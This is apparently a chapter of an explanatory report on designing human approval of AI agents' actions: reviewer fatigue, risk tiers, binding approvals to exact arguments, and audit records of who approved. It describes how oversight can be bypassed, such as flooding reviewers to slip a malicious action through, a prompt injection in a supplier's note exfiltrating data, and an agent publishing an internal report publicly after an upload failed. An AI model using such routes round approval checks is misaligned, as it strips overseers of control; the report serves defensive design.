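Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, a tired person's quick click counts as a success. The training could then favor confident, easily skimmed summaries, which would make careless approval more likely, even if no developer intended this. The paper presents this as a risk and does not demonstrate it in a deployed agent.

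Much of the case for declining skill comes from research on older automation. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge wrote that as a system takes over more of the work, its operators lose the skills and awareness they need when it fails, which she called an irony of automation. Later research found that operators who only monitor a system become less aware of what it is doing. Mitchell and colleagues add evidence from other uses of AI, including a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Writing an essay is quite different from approving a payment, and neither line of research directly measures how overseeing agents affects people.

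There is less evidence about AI agents specifically. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues of experienced developers who oversaw coding agents. The developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also became mentally distant from the code they had to review. Other evidence comes from developers' own accounts, including one in which a developer called the process "stultifying". These sources describe how people oversee agents today, but they don't establish that the same people were better at it before.

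The most direct measurement of lost skill comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four centers in Poland that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Among examinations done without AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% during the three months before the centers introduced it and in 22.4% during the three months afterward.

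van Zyl calls this the clearest real-world demonstration that continuous AI support can reduce unaided performance. Sánchez is more cautious, and with good reason. The study compared two short periods in one country, and the patients or the season could have affected the result. The doctors were also still performing the examinations themselves. Someone who only approves an agent's work gets even less practice, so their skills might decline faster, but that is a guess.

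Mitchell and colleagues argue against expecting people to adapt to agents the way they learned to judge search results. They say people using a search engine have results to evaluate, whereas people using an agent have to authorize actions within a plan that is already running. They also argue that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. That is a good reason to think overseeing agents is hard, but it doesn't show that people get worse at it with time.

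One remedy they propose is for people to regularly do the underlying task without AI. For example, Alvarez could choose the documents for a few emails each month before seeing the agent's selection. If the firm kept the results, it could see whether Alvarez was getting worse at spotting files that should not be sent outside the firm.

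## Choosing which actions a person must approve

Approvers tire and tend to trust the machine, so a firm has to choose carefully which actions it sends them. It should list those actions before the agent starts work and keep a dated copy of the list. If an investigator later finds an action with no sign-off, the list will show whether the firm had decided not to require one or the action bypassed the approval gate.

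### Sorting actions by what could go wrong

A firm can sort actions by whether anyone could undo a mistake, how much harm it would do, whom it would affect and whether it would have legal effect.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for using AI in software security, treats reversibility as its most important criterion because an error that someone can undo is only a setback. A person can restore a deleted draft but can't retrieve an email from a journalist's inbox. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that an action's reversibility doesn't depend on who authorizes it, so a director's approval doesn't make a bank transfer easier to recover.

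The same command can delete a scratch file or a customer database, so a tool's name is a poor guide to how much harm an action could do. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents that manage servers, therefore varies its rules by environment. An agent may make most changes to a development system by itself, but changes to the live system need a person's approval or review.

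The same command can also affect different people. Anthropic notes that sending code to a team's private repository is routine, while sending it to a public one may be a leak. In one incident at the company, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. A rule that allowed uploads without checking the destination would have permitted both.

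Legal effect often begins at a particular step. A draft notice to a regulator commits the firm to nothing, but sending it might.

Changes to the agent's own permissions should be considered separately, because they can undo decisions about which other actions need approval. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for running scientific computing jobs, lets agents edit files in a user's project folders without approval. It always requires approval before they write elsewhere in the user's home directory, where a change could alter what the agent is allowed to do.

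### A three-tier scheme

Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues (2026), in *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations*, propose three tiers for security teams at financial firms. Actions in the first tier run freely. Those in the second need an analyst's countersignature, and those in the third need explicit approval from a named person, with a recorded reason. Their criteria would place six example actions as follows:

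| Action | Tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Summarize a folder of documents | Run freely | It changes nothing and stays inside the firm |
| Draft a notice to a regulator | Countersign | It has no legal effect yet, but the firm may rely on it |
| Block a suspicious internet address for an hour | Countersign | The impact is moderate and the block ends by itself |
| Send the notice to the regulator | Named approval with a reason | It may bind the firm |
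| Email a client's contract to a press address | Named approval with a reason | Nobody can recall it, and it affects a client |
| Pay €20,000 to a new supplier | Named approval with a reason | The money may be hard to recover |

The written reason gives a later reader more to examine than a click does. It also makes approving more work than rejecting. In the *Bias in the Loop* experiment, people accepted more errors because rejecting took more work than approving.

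The criteria can conflict. In an example from Fatouros and colleagues, an agent finds an email that probably impersonates a client and requests a transfer of €184,000. The agent proposes to hold the payment and draft a notice to the regulator. This proposal falls in the second tier, partly because both steps are reversible. But if the email is genuine, the hold delays a client's transfer, and the third tier is supposed to cover actions that affect customers. A firm could avoid the ambiguity by applying the highest tier that fits.

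In this design, the main agent assigns each action's tier and logs its rationale, so an agent that misunderstands an action, or that an attacker has manipulated, could assign it to the tier that needs no human approval. The design is a proposal, and its developers have not yet tested how accurately the agent sorts actions. In *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, the firm instead writes the tiers as rules that a separate gateway enforces. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) suggests that such rules first block anything prohibited, then allow anything on an approved list, and send whatever is left to a person. An action that nobody foresaw then waits for approval.

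AWS also defines the middle tier differently. Its "notify" actions go ahead while an operator is informed, so a record of the notification is not a sign-off.

Sometimes an agent doesn't have time to ask for approval. If an attack spreads in two minutes and an analyst needs ten to review the response, requiring a sign-off lets the attack spread. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* would let the agent block an internet address by itself, within limits set by a named owner. The block must expire automatically, a supervisor must be able to stop the agent, and someone must check a sample of its actions afterward.

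### Why asking about everything can reduce safety

It might seem safest to put every action in the top tier. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simulation to show how that could backfire. The model gives the reviewer a reliability, *r*, which is the probability of catching a dangerous request:

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, load − C))

The load is the number of requests the reviewer has reviewed so far, and C is the number they can handle well. Up to C, the reviewer catches every dangerous request. Each request after that lowers their reliability by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%.

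Suppose C is 25. At 25 reviews, reliability is 1.0. At 45, the reviewer is 20 over capacity, so reliability is 1 − 0.02 × 20 = 0.6. At 65, the reviewer is 40 over capacity, so reliability is 0.2.

Turan simulated human review of 125 actions by coding agents, 83 of which Turan had labeled as dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. An automated guard scored each action for risk, and the simulation sent actions above a chosen score to the reviewer and let the others run. When more actions were sent, fewer dangerous ones skipped review, but more of the dangerous ones reached the reviewer when the reviewer was tired.

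The safest policy sent 64% of actions to the reviewer when C was 10 or 25, and 72% when C was 50. When C was 25, that policy let through 42% of the dangerous actions, compared with 57% when the reviewer saw every action.

These percentages are not a target for a real firm, because two-thirds of the test actions were dangerous, whereas most actions agents request in ordinary work are harmless. Even the best policy sent the reviewer 80 requests, far more than their capacity of 25, because the guard was too poor at recognizing danger to let more actions run without approval. A firm that sorted actions better could send fewer requests and avoid tiring its reviewers.

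The simulation also suggests that an attacker could exploit a policy of asking for approval too often. Turan hid one malicious action behind a stream of routine ones. When the guard sent 88% of the routine actions to the reviewer, a stream of 50 was enough to give the attack a 40% chance of success. When the guard sent only 26%, the attack always failed unless the stream contained at least about 100 routine actions.

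The simulation's main weakness is that Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it in people, and the result follows directly from that assumption. The curve also starts with a perfect reviewer, while most testers in Anthropic's coding study missed the dangerous command even early in a session. The simulation shows that asking more often can reduce safety if people tire in roughly this way, but a firm can't use it to work out how many requests its own staff can handle.

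Turan also reports how a language model judged which actions were risky when it played three reviewers: one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. The three disagreed, with a kappa of 0.52, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The pragmatic persona called 87 actions safe and the cautious one called 45 safe. Since the personas were designed to have different attitudes to risk, the kappa is weak evidence of how much real approvers would disagree.

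*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends that firms set a maximum review load for each person and risk tier. When requests exceed that limit, the firm should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

### Alternatives to a prompt for each action

A firm can also reduce the number of prompts by asking people to approve more than one action at a time, or by using a rule or a model to decide. Each arrangement needs a different record.

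| Arrangement | What it gains | What it leaves unseen | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan approval | A person considers the purpose before work begins | The exact arguments, and later changes of course | The plan's text, and each action the agent took under it |
| Batch approval | A person can compare similar requests | An odd item in a long list | Every item, and any that the approver opened, changed or removed |
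| Standing permission | Routine work doesn't wait | Each later action the rule covers | The rule, its author, scope and expiry date, and each action it allowed |
| Automated approver | Attention doesn't decline with volume | Anything the model doesn't receive | The model's version, instructions, input and verdict |

Claude Code users reject plans much more often than individual approval prompts, which suggests that they scrutinize plans more closely. But a plan can't list everything the agent will need to do, because new sub-goals emerge as it works, as Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*.

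Pausing an agent partway through a task so that a person can check its work can save time. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people supervised agents and repaired their mistakes. They finished 13.5% faster when the agent paused at selected points than when they checked only at the end, and 81% preferred the pauses. Participants could correct the mistakes by redoing the work, so the experiment doesn't show that occasional checks are enough for payments or external emails.

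A person can approve actions in batches if the actions can wait. The firm could hold the agent's outgoing emails as drafts until four o'clock, when Alvarez would review them together and might notice that one of ten is going to an unfamiliar address. The batches have to stay small, though, or Alvarez may sign them without reading them, as Cigna's doctors did.

Standing permissions reduce approval prompts, but people may not use them as designers expect. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned tasks, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or rejected every action. A second group decided only on the ten actions a model flagged,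 which included all seven that went beyond the tasks. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, those with the model's help blocked 53.9%, and those with standing rules blocked 39.6% (97 of 245 cases). Overly permissive rules caused few of the failures in the standing-rules group. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 bad actions that went ahead. They may have assumed that their rules had already filtered out anything objectionable, but the cause can't be isolated because the experiment compared whole designs.

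Describing all 148 actions in the log as "handled under the user's policy" would hide that a person had approved most of them individually.

When a rule or model makes a decision instead of a person, the record should name it and the person who gave it that authority. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* requires a firm to record who made the change each time an agent's limits are widened. That is harder when people grant permissions with casual clicks. Wang and colleagues point out that "always allow" buttons keep expanding what an agent may do, while nothing systematically reduces it. An expiry date on each permission would force someone to reconsider it. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* adds limits on spending and on the number of changes in a given period, and calls for a person to take over after repeated failures. The record should include those limits and show when the agent reached one.

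The record of an automated approval needs to include what the approver received as well as what it decided. According to Anthropic's engineering post, the classifier behind auto mode sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, and it removes tool results because they might contain hostile instructions. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the classifier may be unable to tell whether the agent found that name in a list or invented it. An investigator who reads the full transcript could wrongly assume the classifier had seen the list.

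The record must also show whether the classifier checked the action. In auto mode, file reads and in-project edits normally bypass the classifier, so recording that a session ran in auto mode doesn't show that a particular edit was checked. After the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The log should mark that change, because a person is responsible for the approvals that follow.

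### The case for approving every action

Requiring a person to approve every action avoids the risk of sorting actions incorrectly, which every alternative carries. Yan also tested a model that sorted tools into categories from their descriptions. When Yan simulated a rule that banned a category, the model's errors let through 14% of the tools in that category.

Wang and colleagues argue that human judgment is indispensable because some relevant information exists only in the user's head. If Alvarez promised a client to keep a document private but never wrote it down, no model has access to that promise. They also found in April 2026 that 15 of 21 agents in commercial or public use asked for approval while running, and that none relied on a model alone to judge safety. Anthropic has since made auto mode the default, which weakens the argument from industry practice, but the argument about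 missing information still holds.

Yan's experiment gives the policy some support, since the group that decided on every action blocked the most overreach. But those participants made only 18 decisions, which took them an average of 142 seconds in total. According to Anthropic, permission prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. The policy may work for an agent that makes a few payments a week but fail for one that runs commands all afternoon.

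A person who approves every step can also miss harm that builds up over several steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems harmless to anyone who doesn't know what the file contains.

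In that study, people who saw a conventional prompt approved 55% of unsafe requests. Those who saw the user's original restriction, the relevant history and a statement of the combined effect approved 24%. But their median decision took 33 seconds, compared with 16 for the first group. At that pace, 200 requests would take nearly two hours, so a firm that wants this kind of review will usually have to ask for it less often.

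## Tying the approval to the exact action

Even a careful review achieves little if the software does something other than what the person approved. In many products, the agent has the login it needs to act, and the approval is only recorded in a log. After Alvarez approves the email, the agent could attach a different file, send the right file a week later, after the client has withdrawn consent, or never send anything. The log might read "approved" in all three cases. The sample audit table in Cloudflare's guide has no column for the action's arguments or its result.

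Programmers had this problem before agents. On code-sharing sites, a colleague typically approves a proposed change before it is merged into the shared code. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved*, guidance from an open-source security foundation, warns that unless a project turns on a particular setting, a developer can get approval for one version and then merge another. GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023) announced fixes for some related gaps. Until then, GitHub sometimes combined approvals from separate proposals, so code could be merged even if no single proposal had the approval it needed. A developer could also create the merge on their own computer and add unreviewed changes. GitHub now rejects such a merge unless its contents exactly match the version GitHub generates itself.

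The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets a similar rule for many online payments. The bank must make the customer aware of the amount and the payee, and the customer's confirmation produces a code specific to both. The code works once, and any change to the amount or payee invalidates it. For a batch of payments, the code covers the total amount and the list of payees. On that wording, someone could redistribute the total among the payees without invalidating the code, so a firm that lets people approve an agent's payments in batches should bind the approval to each payment.

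### The guarded-commit design

Bindschaedler and colleagues propose a comparable check for agents, which they call a guarded commit. The "commit" is the moment when a workflow does something it can't undo. Their running example is a coding agent that proposes a change to a shared codebase. Imagine that the agent wants a website to log out idle customers after 10 minutes instead of 30, and that the change touches a source file, a test and the deployment settings. The process would run as follows:

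1. A program called the transaction manager fixes the version of the approval policy that applies. It also notes the current end of the ledger, a list to which software can add entries but whose existing entries it can't change.
2. A validator confirms that every route through the agent's plan to the merge passes through the required approval gate.
3. The reviewer examines a fixed bundle of evidence, such as the changed lines and the test results, and approves, edits or rejects the change.
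4. The manager adds the decision to the ledger, along with hashes of the change and the evidence, the reviewer's identity and credentials, the policy version and the time.
5. A separate program, the commit adapter, compares the ledger entry with the change that is waiting. It performs the merge only if four conditions hold.

The adapter must be the only program with the login that can merge code. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run commands with access to the user's own login, so an agent could skip the check. A firm can prevent this by giving the adapter a short-lived token for each transaction, cutting off the agent's network access to the merge service, or running the agent in a sandbox that doesn't contain the login.

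Keeping the login away from the agent also makes the log more complete. In *Proof of Execution*, a design from the company AlphaBitCore, Rhodes and Kang (2026) base the log's completeness on the rule that only one component can change anything. The agent can act only through that component, so if the component logs each action before performing it, the agent can't leave a gap in the log.

### Checking the four conditions on a code change

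The first condition is that the steps the agent actually took include the right approval. Suppose any developer may approve changes to source files, but only a security engineer may approve changes to deployment settings. The logout change modifies both, so a developer's approval isn't enough. The adapter gets the list of steps from the software that ran them, never from the language model, which could list steps the agent hadn't taken if it made an error or was manipulated.

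The second condition requires the reviewer to have decided under the policy version and ledger state that the manager fixed when the transaction began. If the firm was on version 7 of its policy at that point, an approval given under version 6 doesn't count. But the adapter compares the approval with that fixed policy version, which may no longer be current. A firm that tightens its rules after an incident should therefore also cancel any open transactions.

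The third condition is that the code about to be merged has the same hash as the code in the ledger entry. If the agent adds a line after the review, the hash changes and the adapter blocks the merge. If the reviewer edits the change, for example by replacing 10 minutes with 15, the software applies the edit and adds the new hashes to the entry. The adapter will then merge only the 15-minute version.

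The fourth condition covers cases in which nobody reviewed this particular transaction. For example, a colleague might accidentally remove the logout change, and the agent might propose it again the next day. The software can reuse the first approval if the policy version is the same, the original reviewer still has authority, and the repository, changed lines and test results are identical. If the reviewer has since left the security team, the request goes to a person.

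The ledger entry for a reused approval has to point to the original decision, never to another reuse. This prevents a series of near matches from gradually extending the approval beyond what the reviewer saw. A firm can also let an automated rule decide, for instance on documentation-only changes, but the rule has to pass checks the firm specified in advance.

If the merge service fails after the manager has recorded the approval, the adapter retries with an identifier derived from the ledger entry. A service that supports such identifiers can recognize the retry and avoid repeating the action.

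The design relies on whoever runs the ledger and the adapter being honest, and it handles only one decision-maker at each gate. It also can't show that the reviewer was right. If a reviewer approves the logout change in one second, the entry still passes all four checks.

### What the replay of 271,035 records shows

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested their record format on 271,035 records from public data: 33,056 code changes written by agents, 236,532 machine translations that people had edited for Wikimedia, and 1,447 records of writers using AI suggestions. In total, 252,386 records included the reviewed text or code, and the replay reproduced the recorded hash for every one. The other 18,649 were translations with no final text in the source data.

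The matching hashes show that existing review data often contain enough to rebuild part of such a record. They are weak evidence of safety, because hashing the same file twice should always give the same result. No agent tried to bypass the adapter, and the researchers didn't compare the design with an approval system already in use. The public data had no proof of any reviewer's authority, so the researchers invented credentials to test that check. In a separate test, the validator correctly sorted all 999 plans, but the researchers had written the plans and inserted the faults.

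Reusing an approval is only safe if the match includes everything the person was judging. In the replay, reusing approvals for identical changes would have avoided only 0.9% of the code reviews, because identical changes were rare. Reuse would have avoided 72% of the reviews of writing suggestions, but about 38% of the reused decisions differed from the writer's actual decisions. The matching rule for suggestions compared the preceding text and the prompt but not the suggestion itself, which may explain some of the disagreement.

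For translations, the researchers also tested a rule that skipped review of short, low-risk passages. The rule let through another 8.2% of the translations, and people had made a different decision on about 63% of those. The researchers could trace the extra disagreements to this rule because the ledger named the rule behind each skipped review, rather than recording only "approved automatically".

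### An audit of approvals in real software

In November 2026, an audit tested whether decisions control what happens in existing models and tools. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, required two things of an approval system. A rejected action must never happen. An approved action must happen within a set number of turns, provided that it is still possible and its conditions still hold. At any moment, the unfinished work is:

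pending actions = actions approved in the latest decision − actions confirmed complete

The researchers had to measure both whether agents respected rejections and whether they carried out approved actions, because an agent that did nothing would respect every rejection and one that did everything would carry out every approved action. They judged success by what changed in the test systems and ignored the agents' own reports of what they had done.

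Three models handled requests in a simulated online shop, such as canceling an order or changing an address. Each model was tested on 100 cases twice, once with an approval and once with a rejection. Together they completed 293 of the 300 approved actions and carried out none of the 300 rejected ones. With 100 rejections per model, these results are still consistent with a model carrying out up to about 3.7% of rejected actions.

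The seven unfinished approvals were not all mistakes. In one case, GPT-6.1-Sol canceled one order and asked again about a second that the customer had already approved. In another, it pointed out a price difference in an exchange and asked the customer to confirm, as a careful employee might.

**Harnesses.** The researchers then kept the tool calls fixed, so that any lost action would be due to the harness. Some runs in CrewAI, a framework for building agents, paused for approval where the workflow splits or parallel branches rejoin. In those runs, CrewAI saved the approval but didn't put the approved step back in the queue. It dropped 336 of 672 approved actions and blocked all 672 rejected ones. After the researchers repaired the scheduling code, all 672 approved actions went through.

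When an agent built with Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) proposed two cancellations in parallel and both approvals came back in a single message, only one cancellation went ahead. This happened in all three tasks with each of the three models. When the approvals arrived separately, both cancellations went through. LangGraph and OpenAI's toolkit completed every comparable test in the audit. LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, tells developers to match each answer to the identifier of its own request. A batch approval should likewise store a separate identifier and outcome for each action.

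n8n is a tool for linking apps into automated workflows, many of which users share publicly. Deng and colleagues selected 100 workflows and could compare what happened after Approve and Reject in 59. Four of the 59 carried out the action after Reject. One sent a reply to a customer, one queued a video for production and one published a social media post, all without checking which button the person had clicked. The fourth correctly followed its rejection branch but then set the item's status to "Approved", contradicting the person's decision.

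All four workflows had an approval gate in the right place, so a reviewer who only checked the diagram for one would have passed them. A firm can find this sort of error by clicking Reject in a test copy and seeing what happens.

The audit shows how these failures occur but can't show how common they are. The researchers chose cases likely to cause trouble, and the 672 CrewAI approvals came from only 42 tasks repeated under different settings. CrewAI probably doesn't lose half of all approvals in ordinary use.

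### When an approval goes out of date

Deng and colleagues also tested a bank transfer that a person had approved on condition that a certain reserve stayed in the account. Suppose, using invented figures, that the account holds €12,000, the transfer is for €6,000 and the reserve is €5,000. When the person approves the transfer, it would leave €6,000. Before the agent resumes, another authorized payment of €3,000 goes out, so the transfer would leave only €3,000, which is below the reserve.

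In the audit, a framework called Agno made the transfer anyway in all four such runs with each of the three models. Comparing hashes would not have caught this, because the amount and the payee were exactly what the person had approved. The software has to store the condition in a form it can check, then check it again just before acting.

Withdrawing an approval also failed in another set of runs, where the person withdrew one transfer and approved a different one in a message sent as the agent resumed. Agno executed the old transfer before it processed the message, again in all four runs with each model. Because a message to the agent may arrive too late, a firm needs a way to cancel the pending approval itself. Rhodes and Kang handle this with a list of revoked permissions that the software checks at each action. Actions taken before the revocation still count as authorized.

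To protect the arguments during a wait for approval, *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) has the system save the tool's name and arguments when it pauses and later resume from that copy. The design in *Right to History* resubmits the original action after the approval and checks the agent's permissions again, since they may have changed during the wait. An approval that waits overnight needs both the saved copy and the second permission check.

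Deciding how long an approval should last is harder. *Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) studied five simulated systems, including a wireless sensor network and a program that assigns computing jobs. Eight simulator steps after an automated checker had correctly approved actions, between 3.4% and 24.7% of the approvals were no longer valid, depending on the system. No people were involved, and the figures don't translate into hours or days for a firm because a step can represent a different length of time in each system.

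The study does suggest that one expiry time for every action would work badly. In one system, the share of the checker's verdicts that changed in either direction rose from 16.5% after one step to 32.7% after eight. In two others it was already about 48% after one step and barely moved after that. Shraga and colleagues instead estimate each approval's lifetime from how close the system is to the limit and how fast it has been changing:

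estimated lifetime = distance from the limit ÷ recent rate of change

If a transfer would leave €1,000 more than the required reserve, and the balance has recently been changing by €250 a day, the approval would last four days. In the simulations, this method, with a cap on how long an approval could last, cut the share of outdated approvals to between 0% and 1.8%. But it can block approvals that are still good, and one unusually large payment would make the estimate wrong.

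Instead of estimating, a firm can have the software read a bank balance before it makes the transfer. An expiry time is more useful for conditions that software can't check. If a client agreed by phone that Alvarez could release a document this week, the approval should expire at the end of the week.

A firm also has to decide what happens when nobody answers an approval request. *Right to History* treats a timeout as a rejection, and OpenAI advises developers of cybersecurity agents to block the action if a review times out. The record should still distinguish a timeout from a rejection, because a timeout doesn't show that anyone considered the action and decided against it.

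### Recording what actually happened

An approved tool call can succeed and still cause a change that nobody approved. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent with permission to mark invoice 4711 as paid. The database has an automatic rule that creates a notification whenever someone updates an invoice. The database reports success, but a log of the tool call would include only the invoice update.

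Their system, EffectMatch, starts with a list of the changes that the firm approved. It carries out the action provisionally, lists the resulting changes and compares the two lists before saving anything. The result is "exact" if the lists match, "diverged" if they differ and "indeterminate" if the system can't establish that it has seen every change. For invoice 4711, the result is "diverged", so EffectMatch cancels both the notification and the update.

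Zhang and colleagues tested this on 12 shopping, customer support and travel tasks. In some runs, they omitted, duplicated, altered or added changes. EffectMatch saved the results of all 36 normal runs and rejected all 117 runs with a wrong result. When they turned off the comparison, all 117 wrong results went through. In a separate test, they removed the rule that each approval works only once, and reusing an old approval then caused a duplicate action in all 20 trials.

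The errors were planted, and the researchers had written down the correct result for each task in advance. Few firms could do that for everything an agent does, but it is realistic for repetitive work such as paying invoices, where the same few fields should change each time.

EffectMatch can cancel a change only while it is provisional, which databases allow but many outside services don't. If an agent sends a payment request and the bank's reply gets lost, the firm doesn't know whether the payment went through. A log with only "succeeded" and "failed" couldn't record this accurately, so EffectMatch marks the outcome as indeterminate. It also blocks automatic retries, because a retry might pay the supplier twice.

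The evidence of the outcome should come from somewhere other than the agent, which may be wrong about what it did. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service receiving an agent's request sign a receipt with the time, the result, and hashes of the request and the response. For Alvarez's email, the mail service would sign the receipt. Figuera acknowledges that services currently have no reason to issue such receipts. Until services issue them, a firm can save the confirmation the service already returns, such as a message number or payment reference.

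An action that never ran produces no receipt, so *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) describes separate proofs for actions that the software executed, partly executed, left pending or did not execute. With such a scheme, the approved steps that CrewAI dropped could have stayed on a list of pending work until someone noticed them.

### The fields to record

To tie Alvarez's approval to the email, the firm would need to record at least the following fields, besides those that identify Alvarez and establish the authority to approve.

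| Field | What to store | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action arguments | The tool and every argument, after any edits | Send this text and attachment to press@example.net |
| Artifact hash | The hash of the approved content, plus the hashes of the original and the edit if the approver changed it | The hash of the attached file |
| Policy version | The version of the rules in force at the decision | External email policy, version 7 |
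| Conditions | What must still be true, and how the software or a person will check it | The client has not withdrawn consent, according to the client file |
| Expiry | The last time at which the approval is valid, and how often the agent may use it | 6 March, 18:00, one use |
| Observed outcome | What happened, when, and which system reported it | The mail service accepted the message at 15:40:09 |

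The harness or adapter should store the first five fields before the agent acts, so that it can check the action against them. The outcome belongs in a later entry with the same identifier. The firm can then search each day for approvals with no outcome and find an unsent email before the client asks about it.

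## Recording who approved and with what authority

The record has to identify the person who approved, the role that person held at the time, and the rule that gave the role its authority. Without these details, an approval tied to one exact email doesn't show that Alvarez gave it, or that Alvarez had any right to release a client's document.

| What to record | Weak evidence | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
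| The person | A name that someone typed or the agent reported | The account that signed in, and the sign-in method |
| The role at that moment | A job title from today's staff directory | The role or group, copied from the directory when the person decided |
| The rule | "Manager approval required" | The policy, its version, and the clause that lets this role approve this action |

The server should take the approver's name from their authenticated session. In Cloudflare's sample code, the browser sends the name as ordinary text and the server stores it without checking it. Replacing the sample's fixed "admin" with each user's real name wouldn't solve this, because anyone able to call the function could send a colleague's name. An agent's report is also unreliable, because the agent may mistake an old message from Alvarez for an approval and log "approved by Alvarez".

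Signing in doesn't prove who was at the keyboard. Zhao's proofs about audit records assume that an approval from a signed-in account came from the account's holder, so a firm has to make that assumption reasonable. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) recommends sign-in methods that resist phishing, such as passkeys, which replace a password with a key typically stored on the user's device. For a large payment, a firm could ask for the passkey again when someone approves it, so that access to an unlocked laptop isn't enough to approve it.

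Roles change, so the record should include the approver's role at the time of approval. Suppose Alvarez moved from the client team to marketing in June. Someone who checked the staff directory in September might wrongly conclude that Alvarez had no authority over the document in March. Claude Code can record part of this information. When developers sign in through a Claude apps gateway, log entries include their email address, their groups and their identifier in the company's own sign-in system. Users can't overwrite these fields in their settings.

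A group name such as "client team" doesn't show what its members may approve. The firm has to define that itself, including any limits, such as a maximum payment. If Alvarez was covering for a manager on leave, the record should also show who delegated the authority and for which dates.

### How the link to a person breaks

In Zhao's example, the mail gateway shows four external emails with attachments from the agent's account, but the agent's log contains only three. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that isn't logged, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Nobody can tell which without another record, such as one identifying the program that sent the message. Likewise, if five employees share the account "finance-approvals", the record shows at best that one of them approved.

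An ordinary log may also attribute an agent's action to the user who permitted it, according to *Closing the Audit Gap in Human-to-Agent Delegation*, a guide from Auth0, which sells sign-in software. Kasselman and colleagues' draft distinguishes the two by putting their identifiers in separate fields of the token that the agent presents to other services.

An approval link sent by email should open a page that asks the person to sign in. Suppose Alvarez receives a link that works without a sign-in. If an assistant who can read the inbox clicks it, or anyone who was forwarded the message does, the system records the click as Alvarez's approval. An assistant who has authority to approve in Alvarez's absence should do so under their own name.

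Anyone in a group chat can click an approval button posted there. Claude Tag lets people call on Claude in Slack, where it works under the organization's shared identity, and Anthropic tells administrators not to rely on the log's user fields to identify who tagged it. A firm that takes approvals in chat should therefore store the chat service's account ID for whoever clicked and check that this person is authorized to approve the action.

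### Confirmations and grants

On 4 March, two days before the email to the press address, the agent in Zhao's example sent another email that left much better evidence, with entries written by three separate systems. At 10:02:11 the authorization server recorded that Alvarez had approved a grant naming the recipient and the attachment's hash. At 10:02:14 the agent cited that grant in its log, and a second later the mail gateway recorded delivering a matching attachment to the same recipient.

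Only the agent's own interface recorded an approval for the press email. The firm's policy required a grant from the authorization server, and the server's log contained none, so the email broke the policy even if Alvarez intended to send it. That finding depends on the log being complete. For a third email, the firm had lost the log for the relevant hour, so an auditor couldn't tell whether anyone had approved a grant.

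The distinction between a click and a grant comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) draft on agent identity. An IETF working group adopted Kasselman and colleagues' July 2026 text, and *AI Identity Management System*, the version Zhao quotes, replaced it in September. Under the July text, the agent's software should turn a click in its own interface into an approval at the authorization server before the agent uses a protected service. The draft is a work in progress, and its requirements apply only to people who choose to implement it.

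Usually, the user signs in to the authorization server in a browser and approves the agent's access. The server then issues the agent a token, so the agent never needs the user's password. The draft also bars the language model from accessing the agent's credentials, so hidden instructions in a document can't make the model reveal them.

Agents can also obtain grants on their own behalf, with no person involved. The policy in Zhao's example doesn't count these grants. A firm's record should show each grant's number and who approved it.

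A grant has the advantage that a system outside the agent's control recorded the approval and what it covered. It doesn't show that the person paid attention, since Alvarez could approve a grant as carelessly as a chat prompt.

The draft's minimum list of audit fields would not be enough for a sign-off record. As Zhao points out, it requires a record of the action but not of its arguments, such as the recipient. The July version has a field for the user the agent acts for, but no fields for a different person who approved the action, that person's role, or the rule that gave the role its authority.

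### An approval by phone, step by step

Often the approver isn't looking at the agent's window when it needs an answer. Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) is a protocol that lets software request approval from someone on another device. Following Auth0's description, the press email would go through these steps:

1. The agent's software asks the authorization server for permission to send the email. It specifies the permission it wants and which user to ask, and attaches an identifier for the agent's run.
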